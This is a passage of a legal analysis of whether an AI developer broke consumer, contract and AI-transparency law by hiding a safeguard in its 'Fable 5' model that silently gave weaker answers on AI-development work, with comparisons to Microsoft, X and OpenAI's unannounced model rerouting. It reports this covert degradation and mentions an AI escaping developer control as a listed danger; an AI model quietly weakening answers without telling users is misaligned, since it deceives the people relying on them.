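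No other developer has to follow these commitments. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, makes this point about the DeepSeek decision but regards the decision as a clear indication of what the AGCM expects. In the opening notices, the AGCM made only provisional criticisms, saying that conduct "might" or "would seem" to break the law. To end an investigation, companies also sometimes promise more than the law requires. Few people would argue that the law requires every foreign website with Italian users to translate all its pages.

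Italian law bars the AGCM from accepting commitments if a practice is both manifestly unfair and serious. By accepting them, the AGCM indicated that it did not consider these practices to be both. The decisions are therefore better evidence of what the AGCM considers an adequate warning than of what a court would punish.

Another regulator, AGCOM, also disputed the AGCM's authority. It declined to give the opinions the AGCM had requested because it considered the chatbots similar to search engines and so subject to the EU's rules on online platforms, which AGCOM enforces. The AGCM answered that the chatbots often respond without searching the web, and that consumer law would apply either way. It then closed the cases itself, but no court has settled the disagreement.

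The reasoning on where a warning must appear is still persuasive because it closely follows the wording of Article 7. ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and “hallucinations”* (2026) summarises it as requiring information to be "effective, not merely formal". If a help page four screens away was too remote, one paragraph in a 319-page report would be too remote as well. Anthropic publishes its system cards in English, which would be a further problem for someone who uses Claude in Italian.

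### From false answers to deliberately weakened ones

Whether the fourth Fable 5 safeguard was material to consumers is a harder question. Hallucinations can affect anyone who asks a chatbot a question, but the safeguard targeted technical work that an average subscriber never does. An Italian who used Claude to plan holidays and draft letters would have had no reason to choose differently had they known about the safeguard.

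The small number of people affected is not a complete defence. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so he paid for two providers at once. The Court of Justice held that misinforming a single consumer can be a misleading commercial practice. But that customer had asked a question and received a false answer, while a Fable 5 user would have to show that the average consumer needed the missing information. The user would do better to argue that Anthropic aimed some of its material at developers, and that the average developer needed the information.

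Most of those developers were not consumers, although someone who trains small language models as a hobby would be. Member states may also protect businesses, and Italy's Consumer Code extends the ban on unfair practices to those with fewer than ten employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A six-person software firm in Milan could therefore ask the AGCM to act if it met the financial limit.

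Larger businesses can use a separate EU directive that protects traders from misleading advertising. It focuses on what an advertisement conveys and has no equivalent of Article 7, so a business would have to argue that the launch announcement itself was deceptive, much as it would in the United States.

A claim is also stronger because the safeguard is deliberate. DeepSeek and Mistral could only give a general notice, since neither knows which answers are false. A provider that weakens an answer on purpose knows which answer it weakened, or at least has a classifier flag on record, so it can tell the user. A standing line such as "Claude can make mistakes" would not give users that information, and might even mislead them slightly by encouraging them to attribute a deliberate restriction to ordinary error.

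The AGCM's 2018 decision against Apple over slowed iPhones is the better comparison because it was a formal finding about a deliberate technical change. But Apple's updates affected many ordinary consumers, and consumers notice a slow phone more easily than a weak answer from an AI model.

The Italian reasoning fits OpenAI's conduct in September 2025, when it switched emotional ChatGPT conversations to a different model without marking the change, better than it fits Fable 5. Many of the people affected would have been consumers with personal accounts, and they might have acted on the conversations. Under the AGCM's approach to NOVA AI, they needed to know which model they were using. OpenAI could answer that it had announced the change beforehand and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. But users would have had to look for the information in either case, which is what the AGCM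 objected to in Mistral's help centre.

The visible fallback notices for Anthropic's other three safeguards would probably satisfy Article 7 during use. If Anthropic had hidden those fallbacks, a consumer case would have been much easier to bring than one over the fourth safeguard, because ordinary people ask many biology questions about their health.

Since May 2022, EU law has also required member states to give individual consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Any price reduction would be tiny for a subscriber affected for a day or so in June.

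### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission wants to update these rules through a Digital Fairness Act. It reviewed EU consumer law in 2024 and concluded that the existing directives did not protect consumers enough online. From July to October 2025 it held a public consultation on subjects including dark patterns, addictive design, personalised advertising and pricing, influencers, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

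As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published a proposal. It still describes the 2005 directive as part of its "current Review of EU consumer law on digital fairness." So there is no text to apply to system cards, and a proposal would become law only after the European Parliament and the member states approved it, which usually takes at least a year.

The subjects of the consultation suggest that the act may do little about silent degradation. A ban on specified dark patterns would help if it covered failing to show a significant restriction on the screen where it applies. If the ban covered only pressure tactics, confusing buttons and cancellation obstacles, Article 7 would still govern that failure. Osborne Clarke also says the Commission may deal with some dark patterns through guidance rather than legislation.

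### The United Kingdom's 2024 Act

The United Kingdom replaced its version of the EU rules in April 2025 with the unfair-trading provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains these provisions in *Unfair commercial practices* (2025). The Act's ban on misleading omissions is similar to the one in Article 7, and a company can break it by giving information unclearly or too late.

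The Act is stricter about an "invitation to purchase", a communication that gives a product's characteristics and price. A company that leaves material information out of one, including the product's main characteristics, acts unlawfully whether or not the omission would have changed a consumer's decision. Claude's subscription page would probably qualify as an invitation to purchase. A claimant would then not have to prove an effect on consumers' decisions, which is the hardest part of an ordinary omission case, but would still have to show that the fourth safeguard was a main characteristic of a general-purpose assistant. A restriction that few subscribers would ever encounter is unlikely to count as one, though a rule that sent a large share of health questions to a weaker model would be more likely to.

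The British definition of a consumer is slightly wider than the EU's. It covers individuals acting wholly or *mainly* outside their business, so someone who uses a personal Claude subscription for occasional paid work might still qualify. Companies do not qualify, but separate regulations from 2008 protect them from misleading advertising.

The larger change is that the CMA can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously, it had to go to court. Private claims are harder because the rights to a refund or discount that consumers can enforce themselves cover misleading actions and aggressive practices but not omissions. A subscriber would therefore need to base a claim on what the launch announcement conveyed.

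The CMA does not appear to have issued guidance on hidden changes to a model's answers. In its 2023 review of foundation models, the large models on which AI products are built, it proposed that consumers and businesses be told about the risks and limitations of AI-generated content. That principle would support disclosing a safety intervention, but it is not a legal rule.

### Microsoft's unmentioned cheaper plan

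Regulators in Australia, Italy and the United Kingdom are pursuing Microsoft over how it added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 subscriptions. The Australian case is the most advanced. The alleged omission concerns a cheaper product, not a safety intervention, but the legal theory is that a company misled customers by giving them an incomplete list of options.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft sent subscribers two emails and published a blog post about the change. These allegedly conveyed that customers' only options were to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Customers could also switch to a "Classic" plan, which kept the existing features at the old price, but they could find it only by selecting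 "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

The annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The ACCC believes Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers. If all of them had paid the increase for one year, the total would have been between A$108 million and A$135 million, though some would have wanted Copilot anyway. The ACCC alleges Microsoft deliberately left out the Classic plans. It drew on consumer reports and Reddit discussions to build its case.

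Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The ACCC is seeking penalties and redress for affected customers. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit obtained, or, if the court cannot determine the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the period of the breach.

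The Italian and British investigations began later. Clubic's *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie pour avoir augmenté le prix* (2026) reported in June that the AGCM was investigating the price rise and the discreet addition of Copilot and Designer, Microsoft's image tool. The CMA opened an investigation on July 29. Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) reports that the CMA is examining whether Microsoft misled customers when it raised prices and obscured the Classic plan. Neither authority appears to have announced a decision.

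Anthropic's announcement and Microsoft's emails both appeared to list every possibility but left one out. If the ACCC wins, a Fable 5 claimant could cite the ruling for the principle that an incomplete list can mislead even if every item on it is accurate. However, the claimant's loss would be much harder to calculate. Every Microsoft customer who would have preferred the Classic plan overpaid by a known amount. Anthropic also described the omitted safeguard in a document linked from the announcement, whereas Microsoft's communications allegedly never mentioned the Classic plans.

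Earlier Australian decisions suggest that such a link might not help much. In *ACCC v TPG Internet* (2013), the High Court held that the dominant message of TPG's advertisements was misleading. They offered broadband at A$29.99 a month and stated less prominently that customers also had to rent a telephone line for another A$30. In 2021 the Federal Court found that Google had misled some Android users who saw a setting called "Location History" and did not realise that a second setting also allowed Google to collect their location, even though Google had disclosed the second setting's function elsewhere. Google later agreed to a penalty of A$60 million.

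Australian law is also the most useful of the three systems for business customers. The ACCC limited its case to Microsoft's home plans, but section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans any misleading conduct in trade or commerce, and companies can sue for losses it causes. Silence can breach section 18 if the circumstances create a reasonable expectation that the other party would disclose a fact. A machine-learning company in Melbourne that had relied on Anthropic's developer guides could argue that, because the guides listed three restrictions, it reasonably expected Anthropic to disclose a fourth. It would still have to prove that the safeguard had affected its work, and only Anthropic could have known which answers were affected.

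## European rules on restricting a paid digital service without notice

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, also sets a minimum standard for the digital service itself, and a provider can fall below it without misleading anyone. The directive has applied in the member states since January 2022.

The directive covers contracts under which a consumer pays for a digital service. A chatbot qualifies because the definition includes any service that lets people create, process or access data in digital form. The directive also covers free services if the provider uses customers' personal data for more than running the service and meeting its legal duties, for example to train new models.

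Like the law on misleading omissions, the directive protects consumers, although member states may extend it to start-ups and other small businesses. The most likely claimant over the fourth Fable 5 safeguard is therefore a hobbyist who trains small language models and pays for a personal Claude subscription.

### What a subscriber can reasonably expect

A service must match its contract in quality, functionality and other features. According to the directive's preamble, certain information the seller must give before the sale forms part of that contract. Anthropic could not easily exclude that information with an entire-agreement clause.

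The service must also meet an objective test, whatever the contract says. It must be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for and perform as consumers can reasonably expect. The European Parliament and Council added this test partly for cases where "the contract sets very low standards", so selling a chatbot "as is" does not reduce the provider's obligations. They also recognised that technical restrictions, such as region codes, can affect whether a service performs all its functions.

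Public statements, particularly advertising, help determine what consumers can expect. A provider is not responsible for a statement if it shows that it could not have known about the statement, that the statement could not have influenced the purchase, or that it corrected the statement in a comparable way before the purchase. One paragraph in the system card is hardly a comparable correction of the impression Anthropic gave in its launch announcement.

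It is less certain that the hidden safeguard put Fable 5 below the standard. Most chatbots refuse some requests, and few consumers use one to develop frontier models. Anthropic could argue that limited help with such work is normal for this kind of service. The hobbyist could reply that open refusals are normal, but people who pay for a model do not expect the company to secretly make its answers worse. This reply would be most persuasive if the classifier had flagged harmless work by mistake.

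### A restriction present at launch

Article 8(5) lets a provider sell a service that falls below the objective standard only if the provider "specifically informed" the consumer that a particular characteristic deviates from the standard, and the consumer "expressly and separately accepted" the deviation when entering the contract. The preamble gives ticking a box and pressing a button as examples of acceptance.

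The Fable 5 system card could not meet these conditions. A subscriber who had read section 1.5 might count as specifically informed, but Anthropic did not ask anyone to accept the safeguard. Moving the paragraph into the terms of service would not have been enough either, because subscribers accept all the terms with one click on "I agree".

A prominent announcement can also help a provider by changing what consumers reasonably expect. Someone who subscribed after reading that biology questions might go to a weaker model would find it hard to claim surprise when this happened. But if a provider could excuse any defect just by announcing it, Article 8(5) would have little purpose. The more unusual a restriction is for that type of service, the more reason the provider has to obtain separate acceptance.

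### A restriction added later

A subscription service must meet the standard for as long as the contract lasts. Under Article 19, the provider may make changes beyond those needed to meet it only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. The provider must also inform the consumer clearly and cannot charge extra for the change.

If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the provider has to give reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer then has at least 30 days to leave without charge, unless the provider lets them keep the unmodified service. The preamble lists adapting to new technology, growth in the number of users and "other important operational reasons" as possible justifications for a change. Preventing misuse could also be a valid reason if the contract included it, but a hidden change would still fail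 the notice requirement.

For someone who subscribed on June 9, the fourth safeguard was already part of Fable 5, so Article 8 is the relevant rule. The position of someone who bought an annual plan in January is less clear. If the older models remained available, Anthropic could argue that it had added a restricted model without making the existing service worse. It could not argue this if it had quietly added the safeguard to a model that subscribers already used.

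OpenAI's test in September 2025 fits Article 19 better, because ChatGPT users talking to one model found that another was answering. OpenAI had announced its plan in general terms on its website, but this was not individual notice in a form customers can keep. OpenAI could argue that the effect was minor, especially if the second model's answers were as good, but users who valued the first model's manner in emotional conversations might disagree.

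### Clauses that let a provider limit its service at will

A provider may try to rely on a clause that lets it change the service whenever it likes. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including, at point (k), those that let the seller alter the characteristics of a product or service without a valid reason.

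Judges must examine such terms on their own initiative, so consumers benefit even if they do not know to object. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that a national court cannot rewrite an unfair term to make it acceptable. A provider whose term claims too much discretion may therefore lose all the discretion that term gave it.

A European court could well disregard the clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that lets the company change the service without notice, because it resembles the term described in point (k). Choosing Californian law would not prevent this, since consumers keep the mandatory protections of their own country when a foreign company directs its business there.

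### *Mekić v. X*

In 2024, a Dutch court applied these rules to a hidden restriction. Danny Mekić, an entrepreneur and legal academic, had been on the social network X since 2008 and paid $9.68 a month for a Premium account. In October 2023 he shared a news article about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Soon afterwards, other users told him they could not find his account.

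X had removed Mekić's account from the suggestions that appear as people type a name, and had hidden his posts from search results and from people who did not follow him. Mekić wrote to the company several times and received an automatic reply that referred him to the help centre. In January 2024, after he had sued, X's lawyer confirmed that the post had triggered a temporary restriction, and that a review had found nothing in it that broke X's rules.

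Mekić represented himself under the European small claims procedure, which covers cross-border claims of up to €5,000. X argued that he could still use the service's main functions and that it had never promised unlimited access. X's terms allowed it to stop providing all or part of a paid service at any time and for any reason.

On July 5, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled for Mekić on his contract claim. The judge held that X had not fully provided what Mekić was entitled to expect, even though some functions still worked. X could not rely on its terms because they were unfair under point (k). Preventing the spread of child abuse material would have justified intervening, but the post contained none. X was not excused on the ground that an automated system had made the mistake.

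The judge then considered the duty to explain under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. Article 17 requires a hosting service, which stores information for its users, to give "clear and specific" reasons when it restricts a user's content for being illegal or breaking its terms. The explanation must cover:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it will last
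- the facts behind it, and whether the provider used automated tools
- the law or contract term the provider relied on
- how the user can challenge the decision

X relied on three messages. The first, an automatic reply, contained none of this information. The second was a general description of X's automated checks, which the judge considered too vague, and X could not prove that Mekić had received it. The third, the lawyer's letter, identified the post but did not explain the extent of the restriction or how to challenge it. X also argued that explaining every decision would be disproportionate on such a large platform, but the judge replied that the law sets stricter requirements for large platforms.

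X had to pay Mekić $1.87, about six days of his subscription, and €162.43 in costs. It also had to give him an effective point of contact within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, says the court declared that X had broken Articles 12 and 17 of the Digital Services Act. The judge found those breaches, but his only formal declaration concerned the contract. He refused to make one on Article 17 because Mekić by then knew the reason for the restriction and had not claimed that X's failure to explain it had harmed him.

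*The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) calls the $1.87 the first damages award under the DSA, but the judge awarded it for breach of contract. The case therefore does not establish that a user can recover money solely because a company failed to explain a restriction.

No appeal appears to have followed, and the decision does not bind other courts. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Small claims*, parties in the Netherlands can appeal such a ruling only if the claim is for at least €1,750, and only within 30 days.

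### From a hidden account to a weakened answer

The case closely resembles silent degradation, because an automated system flagged something a paying customer had written and the company reduced the service without telling him. X's argument about its main functions also resembles Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully". If other courts follow the Amsterdam judge, a provider can break its contract by withholding part of a service while the rest works normally.

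But Mekić lost functions he already had, so it was easy to establish what he was entitled to expect. A Fable 5 user would have to establish this from Anthropic's announcement or from what similar services normally provide. X also admitted that it had restricted the wrong person. A customer whom Anthropic's classifier had flagged correctly could complain about the secrecy, but would find it harder to show that Anthropic had no valid reason to limit its help.

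A restriction would also be harder to prove than in Mekić's case, where anyone could check whether the account appeared in a search. Leerssen warns that users may struggle to prove subtler restrictions, such as a platform ranking their posts lower. Restrictions on a language model's answers are even harder to prove, because the user cannot see what the unrestricted model would have written.

### Which chatbots the Digital Services Act covers

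The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects business users as well as consumers, so it would appeal to developers. However, it regulates intermediaries, which are companies that transmit or store other people's information or help users find it. A chatbot that writes its own answers does not fit easily into that category, and the duties vary by type of intermediary.

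| Duty | Who must comply | Position of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: describe restrictions in the terms | All intermediaries | Covers ChatGPT's search function; ordinary chat is unsettled |
| Article 17: give reasons for each restriction | Hosting services | Depends on whether the chatbot counts as a host |
| Article 25: avoid deceptive or manipulative interfaces | Online platforms, except small ones | Covers X, which includes the chatbot Grok; doubtful for ChatGPT |

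The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties this brings, including assessing and reducing risks to society. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's description of ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

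The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the general duties for search engines already applied. They add that the chat function does not necessarily search the web, and that the Commission has not settled how the act applies to that function. Many of the emotional conversations that OpenAI rerouted in 2025 would not have involved a search.

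Anthropic publishes an assessment of Claude's EU user numbers under a rule for online platforms and search engines, so it seems to accept that the act covers at least some of its services. It put the number well below 45 million for the six months to October 2025. A developer using Claude through the API would have more trouble showing that Anthropic was acting as a search engine.

Grok comes under the act through X, which the Commission has already designated. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported the Commission's view that the act could cover AI models built into a designated service. Grok was under investigation when the Commission designated ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

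Even where the act applies, its duties only partly cover weakened answers. Article 14 requires an intermediary to state clearly in its terms any restrictions it imposes in relation to information that users provide, including those it applies by algorithm. A prompt is information from a user, so a rule about which prompts get weaker answers arguably belongs in the terms rather than in a system card. But Article 14 requires only general notice, so a company could comply without identifying any affected answer.

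Article 17 would require notice of each restriction, but only from hosting services, and lawyers disagree about whether search engines qualify. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that search engines do qualify, and that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' prompts and the customised chatbots they create. If ChatGPT is a host, a user might argue that weakening an answer partly suspends the service, which is one of the restrictions a host must explain.

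A provider could respond that it still answered the prompt and hid nothing the user wrote. It might also deny that its reason for acting was that the prompt was illegal or broke its terms. Anthropic, for instance, justified the fourth safeguard mainly on safety grounds rather than by its terms. The Amsterdam judge interpreted Article 17 broadly, but his case concerned posts that other people could no longer find. No court appears to have applied the article to a chatbot's answers.

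Article 25 excludes practices that the law on unfair commercial practices already covers, which limits its usefulness to consumers. It could be more useful to a business user deceived by a platform's interface. The exceptions to Article 17 that permit some secrecy are narrow, and X's argument based on its size did not fit any of them.

### What a user can claim

The Digital Content Directive gives consumers three remedies, but in most cases they must first let the provider fix the problem. The provider must do so free of charge, within a reasonable time and without significant inconvenience to the consumer, unless a fix would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. For silent degradation, a fix could mean restoring full performance or, if the customer was entitled only to an open refusal, making the restriction visible. Anthropic's promise to make its safeguard visible might have satisfied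 customers entitled only to an open refusal, but it would not have corrected the answers people had already received.

A consumer can claim a price reduction if the provider does not fix the service, if the problem returns, or if the problem is serious enough to justify an immediate reduction. The reduction reflects the value lost during the affected period. If a service costing €100 a month was worth 30% less for ten days of a 30-day month, the consumer would get back €10.

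Ending the contract can be worth more to someone who has paid in advance. Suppose a customer buys a €240 annual plan, a hidden restriction makes the service defective in the fourth month, and the customer leaves at the end of that month. The provider would owe €20 for the defective month and €160 for the remaining eight months. A paying customer cannot end the contract over a minor defect, but the provider must prove the defect is minor.

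The directive leaves damages to national law, and the amounts can differ greatly. Leerssen contrasts Mekić's $1.87 with the €27,279 a Belgian politician won from Meta over hidden limits on the visibility of his posts. That claim relied on data-protection rules about automated decisions. EU law also lets consumer organisations bring collective actions, which are more realistic than thousands of small claims when each customer has lost only a few euros.

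For a subscription, the provider must prove that the service met the standard during the period in which the problem became apparent. This helps customers challenge hidden interventions, which only the provider can trace, but they must first notice a problem.

A request for personal data may help a user find out why a service restricted them. Mekić brought a separate case to obtain X's internal moderation notes about him. X released them with large parts blacked out, claiming that they contained trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely rejected this claim because X had not shown that giving him the information would help anyone evade its systems. The court let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, which operators of automated accounts could have used to work out how quickly X responds. X faced a penalty of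 €4,000 a day if it did not comply, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

A European Claude subscriber could similarly ask Anthropic for any classifier flags linked to their account. The request would have to arrive before Anthropic deleted the records, which for most Fable 5 traffic means within 30 days.

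## Laws that require AI documentation, and whether complying with them is enough

Developers used to decide what to publish about a model. California and the European Union now require some of this information, and New York will do so from January 2027. The documents mainly serve regulators, researchers and businesses that build on a model. None of these laws requires a developer to tell users on screen that a safety intervention has affected an answer. Complying with them also does not exempt a developer from consumer law.

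### California's transparency reports

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have additional duties.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, along with "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses." Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The legislature said it aimed to inform "the government and the public," and the statute does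 not mention customers' buying decisions.

SB 53 requires the developer to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, but the report can be part of a larger document, such as a system card. In SB 53 the phrase describes how a company posts a document, while the FTC uses almost the same phrase to ask whether customers are likely to notice a particular fact. A paragraph in a 319-page system card could therefore satisfy SB 53 and still fail the FTC's standard.

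SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to disclose the fourth Fable 5 safeguard. The law requires disclosure of any "generally applicable restriction", which more naturally means a rule about what customers may do with a model than a safeguard that changes how well the model works. The safeguard arguably still counts, since any customer's request could trigger it. A developer might also add a hidden safeguard to an existing model without publishing a new report, because large developers set their own criteria for when a modification is substantial enough to need one.

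The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a danger listed in the definition, such as expert help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Mythos 5 was an ordinary performance claim, so this ban would not cover it. The incomplete list of safeguards comes closer to being covered, but California's attorney general would have to connect the missing safeguard to one of the listed dangers.

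Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company could use this provision to withhold details of how a classifier works, but not to give a misleading account of what remains.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

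Customers might still try to use SB 53 indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that private plaintiffs can sometimes base such a claim on a statute they cannot enforce directly. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, but the statute does not expressly rule out this kind of claim. The customer would have to show that the violation cost them money, which would be difficult if they had never opened the report.

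### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version in March 2026. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026), so it did not apply when Anthropic released Fable 5.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's rules on transparency reports, system cards and redactions almost word for word. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act expressly creates no right for private parties to sue.

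New York has more room to expand its requirements. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, possibly including further publication requirements. The office could conceivably ask developers to list their safety interventions. Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" every two years, but it covers only the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

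### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to give different information to regulators, businesses and the public. It has applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. It must give businesses that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". It must also publish a summary of the training data.

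A company that built a tutoring app on Fable 5 could argue under Article 53 that hidden weakening was a limitation it needed to know about. Article 53 is less useful to the engineers most likely to trigger the fourth safeguard, because they used Fable 5 to write code for training other models rather than building it into a product.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and signatories can rely on it to show compliance. The code includes a standard documentation form that marks which items go to the AI Office and which go to businesses building on the model. Developers of the most capable models also send the AI Office a report on serious risks and what they have done about them. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they can leave out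 anything that would undermine a safeguard. Regulators could therefore know about a hidden intervention when customers do not.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and requires that they come with instructions for the organisation using them. Some press accounts have wrongly applied it to all general-purpose models, but a model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful.

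Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to its requests. Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguard about seven weeks before these powers began.

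### Laws that do require a notice on the screen

Legislators have required on-screen notices for other purposes. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly and conspicuously tell the user that it is artificial. For users it knows are minors, the operator must by default provide a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

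Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, has a similar purpose. Providers must tell people, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

| Law | Information required | Main recipients | On-screen notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Transparency report, risk framework | Government and public | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Government and public | No |
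| AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation, capabilities and limitations, training-data summary | Regulators, businesses building on the model, public | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | That the user is dealing with AI | Users | Usually |
| SB 243 (California) | That the chatbot is not human; break reminders for minors | Users | Yes |

Neither of the last two laws would require companies to disclose silent degradation. A ChatGPT user whose emotional conversation was moved to a different model in September 2025 already knew that both models were machines. Still, California's governor signed SB 243 only two weeks after SB 53, so the state was evidently willing to regulate what appears on a user's screen. That makes it hard to read a similar duty into SB 53, which doesn't mention one.

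### Whether compliance is a defence to a consumer claim

A developer could argue that the legislature has already decided what developers must disclose and where, so if California accepts disclosure in a system card, a court should not also require a pop-up.

Complying with SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other law, because its savings clause makes its duties "cumulative." New York State Senate bill S. 8828 has the same clause. The provision on system cards is also narrow, because it treats the developer as having complied only with the specific paragraphs on transparency reports.

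California courts recognise a limited safe harbour. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct the legislature has clearly permitted. The safe harbour applies only when another law actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. A law that lets a developer publish a report inside a system card does not permit it to advertise an incomplete list of safeguards.

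Food companies have made the same argument about mandatory labels. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), a pomegranate-juice maker sued over a drink called "Pomegranate Blueberry" that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice and 0.2% blueberry juice. Coca-Cola replied that federal labelling rules allowed the name. The Supreme Court held that those rules did not prevent a competitor from suing over a misleading label. A jury later found for Coca-Cola, so a plaintiff who defeats a compliance defence can still lose the case. Gerber's ingredient list was accurate and legally required, but it did not excuse the pictures of fruit on the front of the box.

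Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves EU consumer-protection law unaffected. Under the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, more specific EU rules prevail over the directive where the two conflict. They do not conflict here, because a developer can send its documentation to the AI Office and also tell customers about a restriction. The AGCM could therefore apply its reasoning about chatbot warnings to a company that had fully complied with the code of practice.

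Publishing a required report on time and in full may still help a company show that it did not intend to conceal anything. Intent matters for fraud and for the size of a penalty, but it is not part of the FTC's deception test.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the FTC to explain within 90 days when the FTC Act preempts state laws requiring "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC published its proposal on July 1, almost four months late.

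The FTC claims that consumers expect an AI system to give the most accurate answer it can. Its proposal cites one developer's finding that consumers accept over 90% of answers without checking them, according to Steptoe. The FTC reasons that if a state law makes a company steer its answers towards another goal without adequate disclosure, the law forces the company to deceive people and so conflicts with section 5. The main target is Colorado's AI Act, which the agency says pressures companies to change outputs that could have discriminatory effects.

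This argument has little bearing on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they require documents, not changes to a model's answers. It also would not help a developer defend a hidden safeguard, because preemption would remove a duty under state law but leave section 5 in force. The law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal offers no safe harbour for companies that steer answers to comply with state law.

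According to Spencer Fane, the FTC expects a more prominent disclosure the further a practice departs from what users expect, and considers a passage in the terms of service insufficient. A passage in a system card would probably be insufficient too. The firm adds that the agency is not concerned about blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. That would help Anthropic with its cybersecurity safeguard but less with the fourth safeguard, since building a language model is legal. However, the proposal is largely about ideology. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the proposal's target as undisclosed objectives "including ideological agendas", and the agency might treat a restriction meant to prevent dangerous development differently.

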